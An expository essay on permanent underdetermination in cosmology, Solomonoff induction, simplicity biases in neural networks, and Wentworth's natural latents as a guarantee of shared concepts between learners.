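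Another family of models, in which n_s = 1 − 1.5/N, fits both values. N is the number of e-folds between the formation of the measured ripples and the end of inflation. An N of 47.1 gives 0.9682, and an N of 55.1 gives 0.9728. N depends on *reheating*, the poorly understood process in which the inflaton's energy turned into ordinary particles. Any assumption about reheating is an auxiliary hypothesis, and adjusting it lets the model fit either result, as Duhem would have expected.

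New data will soon settle some of these choices. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) reports a similar shift in n_s with newer data, to 0.9742 ± 0.0030. *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum* (2026) forecasts that two microwave observatories, the Simons Observatory and the proposed CMB-HD, could rule out some or all of the inflation models it considers at more than 3σ, if the current best values hold up. The values of n_s and r are therefore transiently underdetermined, but the potential that produced them may be permanently so, since many potentials would still predict whatever values astronomers find.

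### Dark energy and the fate of the universe

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and cosmologists call whatever causes this *dark energy*. They describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If dark energy is a *cosmological constant*, a fixed amount of energy per unit volume of space, w is always −1. If it is a field that changes over time, like a much weaker inflaton, w can change. Cosmologists usually fit survey data with the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to its size today.

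Evidence that dark energy is changing has grown, but it is not yet decisive. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, combined six years of Dark Energy Survey observations with DESI and microwave background data. They found w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63, 3.0σ from a cosmological constant. When they left out one kind of evidence at a time, the difference ranged from 2.3σ to 3.2σ. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, got results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ, depending on the supernovae they used and the formula they fitted. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference for changing dark energy in DESI's own data, but a 2.8σ preference when it added the microwave background.

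The European Space Agency's Euclid telescope should help. Its first main data release came out in November 2026, but according to *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026), cosmologists won't get the data products they need for this question until June 2027.

Even if surveys show that dark energy is changing, they may never show which field is responsible. Any such field has moved only slightly while dark energy has dominated the universe, so again we see only a short stretch of its potential. Compare two potentials, in units that make each equal to 1 at its peak:

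Hilltop: V = 1 − x²/4

Cosine: V = (1 + cos x)/2

The hilltop and cosine potentials are nearly equal at x = 0.2, where their values are 0.99000 and 0.99003. By x = π, the cosine potential has fallen to its minimum of 0 and the hilltop potential to about −1.47. Wolf and Read point out that potentials like these imply very different futures. With the hilltop potential, the energy eventually becomes negative and the universe collapses, whereas with the cosine potential, the field settles around the potential's minimum and the acceleration ends without a collapse. An observer in the far future could tell which was right, but nobody can obtain that evidence now.

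The survey results could also rule out all of these models together, since two permanently tied models can both be wrong. At half the universe's present size, the values from Abbott and colleagues give w = −0.82 − 0.63 × 0.5, or about −1.13. No single field of the simplest kind can take w below −1, and the ties that Wolf and Read describe are between fields of that kind. The surveys have not shown that w really crossed −1, because a straight-line formula can cross it even when the changing w it approximates does not. Wolf and Read expect that more complicated fields would make the underdetermination worse, since they have more adjustable parts.

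### Attempts to break the deadlock

Wolf and Read consider three responses to such ties: choosing one model for reasons beyond its fit to the data, building a broader theory that includes all the models, and keeping only what the models share.

The best candidate for a preferred model of inflation uses the Higgs field, the only field of the right general type that physicists have found. The Higgs field of standard particle physics would have made the density ripples far too strong. But if it also interacts directly with gravity, as quantum theory gives some reason to expect, it can produce ripples like those we observe. Wolf and Read think that if the measured r matched this model, it would be hard to take the other candidates seriously. Starobinsky inflation makes almost the same predictions, so their judgment depends on the prior credibility of a known field. Balkenhol and colleagues treat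 the two models as differing only in their reheating. When they include DESI's data, they find a 2.9σ discrepancy with the Higgs model.

Physicists have also built a broader theory of inflation, with adjustable functions that can reproduce each model's behaviour. It helps them survey the possible observations, but it doesn't show which model is correct. It also stops applying when inflation ends, so physicists need a specific model to explain how the inflaton then produced ordinary matter.

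Keeping only what the models share works better for dark energy. Near the field's present value, almost any simple potential is approximately V₀ ± ½m²φ², where V₀ sets the energy and m is the field's mass. Wolf and Read recommend using this formula for cosmology, just as engineers describe water by its density and viscosity without tracking molecules. The formula leaves out nothing that current surveys can measure. It is safe to believe because it omits what the rival theories disagree about, but some of those disagreements matter. For example, the formula alone can't settle whether the universe will collapse, since the hilltop and cosine potentials share it.

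### Differences too small to measure

The philosopher J. Brian Pitts described a related kind of permanent underdetermination in 2010, in which rival theories make different predictions but the differences can be arbitrarily small.

Physicists normally assume that the photon, the particle of light, has no mass. If it had a small mass m, light of energy E would travel slower than c, the usual speed of light, by a fraction of about (mc²)²/2E². Halving the mass would cut the slowdown to a quarter. An experiment that finds no slowdown therefore rules out only masses above some limit, and a more precise experiment can lower that limit but not to zero. Physicists might someday refute the massless theory by measuring a photon mass, but if the photon has none, no experiment can rule out every theory that gives it one.

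These theories make different predictions, so Norton's suspicion that equivalent theories are one theory in two wordings doesn't apply to them. Wolf and Read note that the problem also affects constructive empiricists because the predictions differ.

A photon mass below the experimental limit makes no detectable difference to the measurements that set the limit. It makes a larger difference to the theory, because a symmetry that holds exactly for massless photons fails in the simplest theory with massive ones, however light they are. Unlike Pitts's example, inflation models have no special massless theory that the others approach. As in his example, though, theorists can adjust many of the models until their predictions agree more closely than any instrument can check.

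### Universes that look the same from inside

Earman's example of universes with undetectably different shapes leads to the strictest results on permanent underdetermination. Suppose space is a circle 30 billion light-years around that doubles in size at regular intervals. Measured on the original circle, a ray of light covers 5 billion light-years during the first doubling, 2.5 billion during the second, 1.25 billion during the third, and so on, so it never covers more than 10 billion in total. An observer can therefore see at most 10 billion light-years in each direction, which is 20 billion of the circle's 30 billion. Everything would look the same to the observer if space were an infinite line on which the same contents repeated every 30 billion light-years.

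The philosopher David Malament studied such cases in 1977 and suspected that they were typical of general relativity, which John Manchak proved in 2009. For almost every spacetime the theory allows, there is another with a different overall structure in which some observer could have seen the same things as an observer at any given place and time in the first.

The theorem assumes that an observer can know everything about events from which a signal travelling no faster than light could have arrived, and nothing about other events. It excludes spacetimes in which some event has the entire universe in its past, which can happen only if there are time loops. It also assumes that any spacetime permitted by the mathematics of general relativity can be a rival. The proof builds the rival by taking infinitely many copies of the original universe, cutting each one outside the region that a particular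 observer can see, and joining the copies along the cuts. The laws that hold in each small region of the original also hold in the rival.

Although we constantly draw conclusions about things we haven't seen, Norton argued in 2011 that ordinary induction doesn't favor a single universe over a chain of spliced universes that looks just like it from inside. Induction lets us infer that unseen regions resemble the ones we see, but every small region of the spliced universe also resembles them. As with the sealed music box, a preference for the single universe has to come from priors, in this case ones that give less weight to contrived shapes.

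### What makes a tie likely to last

In *Cosmology as Representation*, Profumo (2026) draws on the philosopher Chris Smeenk to explain why cosmology is so prone to underdetermination. Cosmologists can observe only one universe, and only from inside it. They can't rerun it, vary its starting conditions or change one part to see what happens to the rest. They can't remove the inflaton, the field proposed to have driven inflation, the way geneticists could destroy the DNA in an extract to see what changed. Inflation may also have happened at energies around a trillion times higher than the largest particle accelerator reaches.

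Dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together, shows how important it is to be able to intervene. Measurements of cosmic expansion and the growth of structure fit almost any heavy particle that barely interacts with others, so those measurements alone leave dark matter's identity as underdetermined as that of dark energy. But dark matter should be passing through the Earth, so physicists can build detectors for it. They have found nothing so far, and a background of neutrinos will eventually hide the faintest signals. Still, a confirmed detection would let physicists study the particle directly, which is why Ferreira and colleagues are more hopeful about dark matter than about dark energy.

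The number of independent quantities scientists can measure also matters. Einstein used the jittering of grains in water to estimate the size of water molecules, but measuring the jitter more precisely would never have revealed how atoms are built. Physicists learned that largely from spectroscopy, which gave them many sharp lines of colour for each element and showed how those lines shift in electric and magnetic fields. Ferreira and colleagues think cosmology is still at the stage of the jittering grains. Measuring n_s to another decimal place would eliminate some models, but it would not test something different, as each new spectral line did.

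A tie is therefore most likely to be permanent when there is only one system to study, nobody can intervene in it, and the relevant traces are gone, with those that remain reducing to a few numbers. The loss of traces is the hardest condition to confirm, as Turner found. Wolf and Read accept that an unforeseen revolution in cosmological observation might prove them wrong too. But dinosaur feathers existed in enormous numbers and palaeontologists could compare them with the feathers of living birds, whereas cosmologists have no second universe to compare with ours. Manchak's theorem would also still hold if every trace of the early universe had survived.

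## Whether a preference for simplicity can break the tie

When no further observation can decide between two theories, people usually choose the simpler one. Hardly anyone believes that we live in one of Manchak's chains of spliced universes, although it would look the same from inside if we did. Simplicity is one of the *theoretical virtues*, the features other than fit to data that scientists use to choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn's list, as Tulodziecki gives it, also includes unification, consistency, fruitfulness and the absence of assumptions invented to save the theory. Other writers add explanatory power and scope, the range of phenomena a theory covers.

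Virtues such as simplicity could settle even permanent ties if they are signs of truth. But if they only make a theory easier to use, everyone might adopt the same theory and still have no more reason to believe it than its rival.

### Signs of truth or conveniences

Ancient astronomers faced a choice of this kind. They believed that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles, but winter was six days shorter than summer, so the Sun seemed to speed up in winter. Around 200 BC Apollonius of Perge showed that two models could explain this. In the eccentric model, the Sun moves steadily around a circle whose centre is some distance from the Earth. In the epicyclic model, the Earth is at the centre of a large circle, and the Sun rides on a small circle that travels around the large one.

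Let **d** be an arrow of fixed length and direction, and let **r** be a longer arrow that turns steadily once a year. In the eccentric model, **d** runs from the Earth to the centre of the circle, and **r** runs from there to the Sun. In the epicyclic model, **r** runs from the Earth to the centre of the small circle, and **d** runs from there to the Sun. Since **d** + **r** = **r** + **d**, the two models always put the Sun in the same place.

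Ptolemy preferred the eccentric model because it needs only one motion. But an astronomer who cared more about keeping the Earth at the centre could prefer the epicyclic model. Carrier thinks such cases help philosophers see what scientists value besides agreement with the evidence, since the evidence can't explain a preference between equivalent models. Such cases don't show whether those values lead to the truth.

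Quine called the considerations that guide rational revision pragmatic. He thought we posit even physical objects because they give our experience a manageable structure, and he did not think rational belief had to meet any higher standard. Van Fraassen, by contrast, thinks virtues such as simplicity give us reasons to use a theory or work on it, but no reason to think it true.

Many realists, including Stathis Psillos and Paul Churchland, count theoretical virtues such as simplicity as evidence alongside a theory's observational success. In 2018 Samuel Schindler argued that a theory with all five of Kuhn's virtues is likely to be true. Realists then have to explain why theories with these virtues would be true more often, and Tulodziecki notes that few have tried. They could check how often simple theories turned out to be true in the past, but not where two theories were empirically equivalent,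 because historians have no independent record of which was true. A good record elsewhere would have to carry over to these cases, which nobody can check.

Tulodziecki argues that even if the realists proved their case, theories could still tie on virtues. One theory might explain more while its rival unifies more, and nobody has a way to weigh explanation against unification. Some virtues also depend on what else scientists believe. During the sixty-year dispute over whether continents move, for example, how well each theory fitted with the rest of science depended on which other theories one accepted. In a serious dispute both sides have a good theory, so scientists rarely have to choose between a theory with all the virtues and one with none.

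Her own proposal, the *Epistemic Labour View*, starts from the idea that science has many knowledge-related goals besides truth. A virtue counts in a theory's favour when it helps scientists toward a goal they are pursuing at the time. Simplicity might therefore be a good reason to choose a theory in one dispute and irrelevant in another, and only historical research can show which. This is a plausible account of how scientists handle ongoing disputes, but it offers less help with a permanent tie, because a virtue can serve such a goal without making the theory more likely to be true. Tulodziecki also accepts that some ties will remain.

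### What Bayes's rule leaves to the prior

Simplicity can enter Bayes's rule through the prior, if simpler theories are given higher prior probabilities. If theories A and B are empirically equivalent, they assign the same probability to every possible observation, so no evidence can change the prior odds between them. Anyone who wants to break the tie therefore has to defend a particular prior.

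The most ambitious attempt to define the right one came from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964. He imagined running a computer on a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of length L bits is 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program a weight of about one in a million. The computer has to be a *universal machine*, meaning one that can run any program that any other computer can run. *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines the prior probability M(x) of a sequence of observations x as the sum of these weights over all the programs whose output begins with x:

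M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), for every program p whose output begins with x

The best-known *simplicity prior* is Solomonoff's. It gives short programs much more weight than long ones, so sequences with a simple pattern are more probable. The length of the shortest program that produces a sequence x is called the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the approach, argues that it follows both Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. Most rivals made from a theory by a recipe get less weight than the theory itself, because a program for the rival normally contains a program for the original theory plus extra code.

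### Two machines that disagree

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x, the shortest programs for x on U and on V differ in length by at most c. This is because each machine can imitate the other. Putting a translator in front of a program for V lets it run on U and adds only the translator's length, which depends on the two machines but not on x.

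That sounds reassuring until we compare two particular theories. Suppose the shortest programs for A and B have the following lengths:

| Machine | Program for A | Program for B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| V | 130 bits | 105 bits | about 33 million to 1 for B |

On U, the program for A is 10 bits shorter than the program for B, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. On V, the program for B is 25 bits shorter, and 2²⁵ is about 33 million. The length of A's program differs by 30 bits between the two machines, and the length of B's differs by 5, so the table is consistent with the invariance theorem if the theorem's constant is at least 30.

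If the theories make different predictions, enough data will eventually outweigh this disagreement. Suppose A is true, and each observation is twice as probable on A as on B. Each observation doubles the odds in favour of A. Someone who started with V's prior reaches even odds after 25 observations and 1,024 to 1 for A after 35. After 100 observations, that person favours A by 2⁷⁵ to 1, and someone who started with U's prior favours it by 2¹¹⁰ to 1. Both are then practically certain of A.

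If A and B are empirically equivalent, observations don't change the odds between them. After a million observations, the person using U still favours A by 1,024 to 1 and the person using V still favours B by 33 million to 1, because they both prefer the simpler theory but disagree about which one is simpler.

We can easily build a machine on which any theory we like has a short description. For example, we can modify U so that if a program starts with a 1, the machine prints ten zeros followed by ones for ever, and if it starts with a 0, the machine runs the rest of the program as U would. The new machine is still universal, and any program for U needs only one extra bit to run on it. But "ten zeros, then ones" now has a one-bit description, which is shorter than the description of "zeros for ever". In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth calls such machines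 "gruesome", after Goodman's invented word "grue". On a machine of this kind, "all donuts are schmelicious" could be simpler than "all donuts are delicious".

### Agreement about predictions

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. They rely on a theorem about the *merging of opinions* that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose Ann and Bob assign probabilities to everything they might observe, and whenever Ann gives an event positive probability, Bob does too. Then Ann assigns probability 1 to the two of them merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as they see more of the same observations. If Ann also gives positive probability to every event to which Bob does, each expects to end up agreeing with the other.

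Solomonoff's priors meet this condition for any two universal machines, U and V. Because U can simulate V, U's prior gives every sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that V's prior gives it. The same holds with U and V swapped, so anything with positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under the other.

The "events" in the theorem are only possible observations, such as the next reading on a gauge or the proportion of heads in an endless series of coin tosses. "A is true rather than B" isn't such an event when A and B are empirically equivalent, because even the complete series of observations would not settle it. The theorem is therefore consistent with Ann being nearly certain of A and Bob nearly certain of B while they agree on every forecast.

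A second kind of guarantee limits how many mistakes a learner will make along the way. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and zero for certainty. If a learner combines the forecasts of many theories, each with its own prior weight w, the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least w times the probability that a given theory assigns. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds that theory's by at most −log₂ w bits. Sterkenburg (2026) proves this in *Solomonoff induction* for finite sequences of any length.

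If the learner gives the theory a prior weight w of 2^(−100), its total log loss will never exceed the theory's by more than 100 bits. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a similar bound for his own predictor. If a program of L bits generates the true probabilities, the expected squared errors in the predictor's probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 × L, or about 35 for a 100-bit program, even over an endless sequence.

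These bounds also apply only to forecasts. When A and B are equivalent, a learner using U loses at most 100 bits more than either theory because it gives weight to A, and a learner using V loses at most 105 bits more because it gives weight to B. The two learners predict well because of different theories, and neither would predict better by switching theories.

### Critics of the universal prior

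Sterkenburg, a philosopher who works on machine learning, thinks people read too much into the invariance theorem. For any two fixed machines, the difference between the complexities they assign to a sequence becomes negligible relative to its length as sequences get longer. But for a given sequence, we can make the difference as large as we like by our choice of machines. People who ask whether one particular theory is simpler than another are in this second situation, since their data are fixed and the choice of machine is still open.

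Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictor works. The predictor learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some weight, and it would still learn them however it divided the weight. The same priors can be written as mixtures of hypotheses with no mention of short programs. In practice, he says, the advice to imitate this predictor amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible.

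One reply is to look for a privileged machine. Most people would say that a machine with a special instruction for "ten zeros, then ones" is less natural than one without it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* explores whether some machines really are more natural, but Neth finds its discussion inconclusive. Sterkenburg allows that a good argument for one machine may exist. That argument, rather than the general theory, would then be the reason to favour A over B.

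Another reply relies on merging. Neth grants that merging gives Solomonoff's priors some objectivity in the long run, but argues that no actual learner can benefit from this. No computer can calculate these priors exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every sequence. A real system must use a computable approximation, and approximations need not merge.

Neth's argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor of zeros and ones, it builds a sequence in which the next digit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below a half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence, yet the predictor never gives the digit that comes next a probability above a half, so it can never learn the pattern. A different predictor may learn it easily. For example, if a predictor always gives both digits a probability of a half, the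 construction produces an endless string of zeros. After a thousand zeros, that predictor still gives 0 a probability of a half, while another that gave "always zero" a substantial probability from the start now gives 0 a probability close to 1.

Two approximations can therefore disagree about which events have zero probability, in which case the merging theorem doesn't apply. Their disagreement can even grow, according to a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that Neth cites. If one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give some probability to their disagreement reaching its maximum as both are updated on the same evidence.

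Solomonoff's defenders could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but they would then be assuming that the world doesn't produce those sequences. They could also say that a learner's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximation is just a tool for calculating with it, but Neth doubts that a brain or a computer could have a prior that it can't compute.

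Neth's dilemma shows that merging isn't guaranteed, but not that it usually fails. Each of Putnam's sequences is constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and there is no evidence that such sequences are common in nature. The dilemma hardly matters for equivalent theories, since even the exact priors don't lead people to agree on those. It does matter for AI systems that disagree about predictions, because shared data alone may not resolve even those disagreements.

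### Which functions neural networks prefer

Training a neural network adjusts numbers called weights until the network's outputs match the training data. Large networks have so many weights that a huge number of settings fit that data perfectly but produce different outputs on other data. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones, and the networks still learned them almost perfectly. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks classified new images well, even though they could also have fit the data with rules that were useless for new images.

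In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a textbook example of underdetermination. Something other than the data has to select among the perfect fits, and many researchers believe it is an inductive bias toward simplicity that nobody deliberately built in.

The simplest case is a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a right answer of 2, any weights that add up to 2 will fit. Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Starting from zero, it raises both weights equally until each is 1. Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest *norm*, meaning the lowest sum of squared weights. Its sum is 2, compared with 4 for weights of 2 and 0.

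But the preferred solution depends on the units. Suppose someone records the second input in tenths, so that the same example becomes 1 and 10. Gradient descent then raises the second weight ten times as fast as the first and stops at weights of about 0.02 and 0.198. For a new case where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the original model predicts 1 and the rescaled one predicts 0.02. Both models were trained by the same method on the same facts, so the problem of the two machines arises here too.

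Larger networks also favour functions that are simple by some common measures. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied networks that take seven binary digits and answer yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers in a row and checked how far a standard compression method could shorten the string. The probability of getting a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

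They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test, while the networks did well when the target function was simple.

Earlier studies had found the same bias but could not show that it caused the networks' good performance. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by spreading the initial weights more widely, which weakens one type of network's preference for simple functions. With the weaker bias, the networks did much worse on simple targets, though they did badly on very complex targets either way. So the bias helps when the world is simple in the same respect and would hurt if it were not.

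Later work broadly supports these findings but shows that the bias depends on the network's design. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes research in which untrained networks with random weights mostly computed functions of a characteristic, often low, complexity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that other researchers have designed networks that favour complex functions. It also cites a study of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which found that they prefer simplicity so strongly that they fail to learn from some deliberately constructed noisy data.

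*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) directly links small weights to Solomonoff's prior. Musat considers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision. For a function whose shortest program has K bits, he proves that the ratio between the smallest norm of a network that computes it, in suitable units, and K/log₂K approaches 1 as K grows. Training that penalizes large weights would therefore come close to finding the shortest program, if it found the best possible solution. Real training may not, and Musat's preliminary results suggest that the full range of likely networks does not follow Solomonoff's prior. The absolute difference between the norm and K/log₂K can also still be large, so the result can't be used to predict which of two functions of similar complexity training will favor.

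Sterkenburg and colleagues object that none of this explains why networks predict well. In classical learning theory, a learner's training errors are provably a good guide to its future errors if it chooses from a sufficiently limited class of models. The guarantee depends on the class, and the individual models in it can be as complicated as we like. A class can also look simple without being limited. The curves y = sin(ax) have one adjustable number, a, yet with the right a they can separate arbitrarily many suitably placed points into any two groups. There is no comparable theorem that a simple individual model will predict well, and whether a model counts as simple depends on the language we use to describe it.

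They consider two ways to fill the gap but don't endorse either. The world may be simple, though that is a lot to assume, or people may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The gap matters less for convergence than for truth, because networks with the same bias could agree even if the bias didn't suit the world.

### The same function from different internal models

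Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its outputs, so two networks that give the same answers to all 128 questions count as the same function. Take the function that says whether a string of seven binary digits contains an odd number of ones. One network might track whether the count so far is odd or even, switching at every 1. Another might count all the ones and check whether the total is odd. Because their answers are identical, the measure assigns them the same complexity and probability. A bias over functions can explain why both networks learned this function instead of another, but not why they compute it in different ways.

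Empirically equivalent theories are in the same position as the two networks. If one AI's world model corresponded to Lorentz's theory and another's to Einstein's, and both answered every question about experiments correctly, they would satisfy a preference for simple input-output functions equally well.

A preference could still apply to the internal workings. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show how a Bayesian learner can favour one program over another that computes the same function. They let each instruction in a program vary continuously, so that the computer sometimes misreads it. Each correct program is then surrounded by a region of slightly faulty ones. A large part of this region still predicts well if the program has built-in error correction, because many small faults don't affect its output, but hardly any of the region does if every instruction is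 critical.

The *learning coefficient*, λ, measures this, with lower values for more tolerant programs. In the theory that Murfet and Troiani build on, the weight of the region around a correct program shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−λ) after n observations. If two programs have coefficients of 2 and 3, a thousand observations shift the odds between their regions by a factor of about 1,000, even though the programs always give the same outputs. This is consistent with Bayes's rule, because the data rule out the faulty programs near one faster than those near the other, while the odds between the two exact programs don't change.

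So equivalent internal models need not be equally likely to emerge from learning. But Murfet and Troiani prove their results for idealized programs rather than trained networks, and their measure favors models that tolerate faults, which are not necessarily more likely to be true. Which model tolerates faults better might also depend on how a system's parameters are organized.

### What would make learners share a measure

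A preference for simplicity breaks ties for learners that share a measure of it. None of the mathematics supplies that shared measure, but separately built systems could still have one, most obviously because people build them alike. Two networks with similar designs and training methods, and with inputs in the same units, will probably have similar biases. Engineers can also add a bias deliberately, such as a preference for Newtonian forces. Such agreement reflects the engineers' choices and gives no reason to expect a system built differently to agree.

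Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose that a more general pressure explains why artificial networks resemble parts of the brain. Brains and computers both have limited resources, so both need compact models. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them, is compact until conditions change and it has to store exceptions. Suppose the shortcut saves 100 bits at first but requires 5 bits of exceptions in each new environment. After 20 environments the saving is gone, and from then on a model that picks out the cow itself is more compact.

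They suggest testing their proposal by holding a network's data and design fixed, varying the changes in conditions it experiences, and checking whether its resemblance to the brain depends on those changes or only on its accuracy. Without this test, shared images, tasks and designs could explain the resemblance without any general principle.

Even if they are right, this pressure only separates models that make different mistakes. Equivalent theories make the same mistakes in every environment, so they require the same stored exceptions. A system choosing between them could compare only the lengths of their descriptions, which again depend on the language used. Musat mentions a suggestion by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure a program's length given all the information the learner already has. Learners with similar backgrounds would then have short programs for roughly the same theories,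 but a learner with a different history might need a long program for a theory that the others could state in a few bits.

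## What agreement in prediction guarantees about shared concepts

Suppose two indicator lights are each on half the time and match 90 percent of the time. In Bob's model, the second light copies the first with a 10 percent chance of error. In Alice's, both lights copy a hidden switch, each with about a 5.3 percent chance of error. The two models give the same probability to everything Alice and Bob could see, but Bob's concepts don't determine Alice's, because when the first light is on, there is only about a 94.7 percent chance that the switch is on.

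Merging of opinions can bring learners' forecasts into agreement, but it does not guarantee that they share concepts. Bob's concepts can express Alice's if and only if her latent variable is a function of his, meaning that the value of his determines the value of hers.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If the *natural abstraction hypothesis* is true, such translations should usually exist. An abstraction keeps a few facts about a thing and drops the rest. For example, six numbers can describe the position of a water bottle made of countless particles. On AXRP, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans use, and they consist mainly of information that still matters far away. He has proved that where things act directly only on their neighbours, the only information that matters far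 away is information that is passed along almost perfectly. For example, a gear's speed affects the rest of the machine, but the effect of any one atom's motion is soon lost in noise.

Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. A million-bit picture can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and any set of those forms could be the meaning of "apple". A child who had to eliminate the wrong sets one example at a time would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, but children need to see only one or two apples. They must therefore favour a small number of candidate meanings from the start. This is good evidence that children share an inductive bias, but the bias could come from their similar brains rather than from the world.

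He concedes that a system can succeed without using familiar concepts. It could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, and still behave perfectly. But he expects training to favour natural abstractions, because it favours strategies that still work after small changes to the system or its data.

Yudkowsky "basically rejects" the hypothesis, as Wentworth puts it in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. On Wentworth's account, the main worry is that even if a human concept can be translated faithfully into the AI's own terms, the translation would be very long, so directing the AI at the concept would take great precision. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI might have separate categories for how readily a problem yields to each of seven methods, but no general concept of "easy to understand". One commenter answered that an AI that predicts people will need to represent their values, since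 those values affect what people do. This is a good reason to expect a concept of human values somewhere in the model, though the AI need not share those values.

### Two conditions for a translation

Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be certain of a translation without knowing which latent Bob uses. Their answer requires a latent to meet two conditions. A latent *mediates* between two parts of the world if the parts are independent once we know its value, so that it explains everything they have in common. It is *redundant* if we can work it out from either part alone. They call a latent that meets both a *natural latent*.

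For instance, two witnesses watch the same coin toss. Each writes the result in a notebook, then rolls a die in private and writes that down too. The coin's result is a natural latent because we can learn it from either notebook, and once we know it, reading one notebook doesn't help us predict what else is in the other.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, assign them the same probabilities, and each use a mediating latent. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

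In the exact case, if Alice's latent is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Because Bob's latent mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

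For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

Bob's latent may contain more information than Alice's. If he models the notebooks with "the coin and the first die", his latent determines the coin, but Alice's doesn't determine the die. When both latents are natural, each determines the other.

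Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the general theorem allows errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that the two parts still share once we know the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see one part. Once we know Bob's latent, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In a reply to *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his earlier results to approximations.

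### A biased coin and a noisy pair of lights

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the batches almost always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, so by the theorem the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

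The majority is a crude summary, though, and the exact bias is harder to recover from one batch. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures how much information the second batch adds about the bias once the first is known. The second batch doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit however long the batches are. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from one batch, but then the batches share some information that the rounded figure doesn't account for. For two normally distributed measurements that agree almost perfectly, the best compromise has errors of about a fifth of a bit.

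Half a bit is a smaller fraction of the shared information when the batches are larger. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and two batches of a million share about 8.9. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* therefore counts a die's bias "to reasonable precision" as an approximate natural latent.

The two lights share 0.531 bits of information, but no latent meets both conditions exactly. A redundant latent would have to be something that can be computed from either light alone. Since all four combinations of on and off sometimes occur, only a constant qualifies, and a constant can't explain why the lights tend to match. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives Alice's hidden switch as the simplest latent that does explain it, and the switch carries 0.873 bits of information about the lights, more than they share. One light leaves about 0.3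 bits of uncertainty about the switch, so the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent leaves no more than 0.6 bits of the switch's original one bit of uncertainty.

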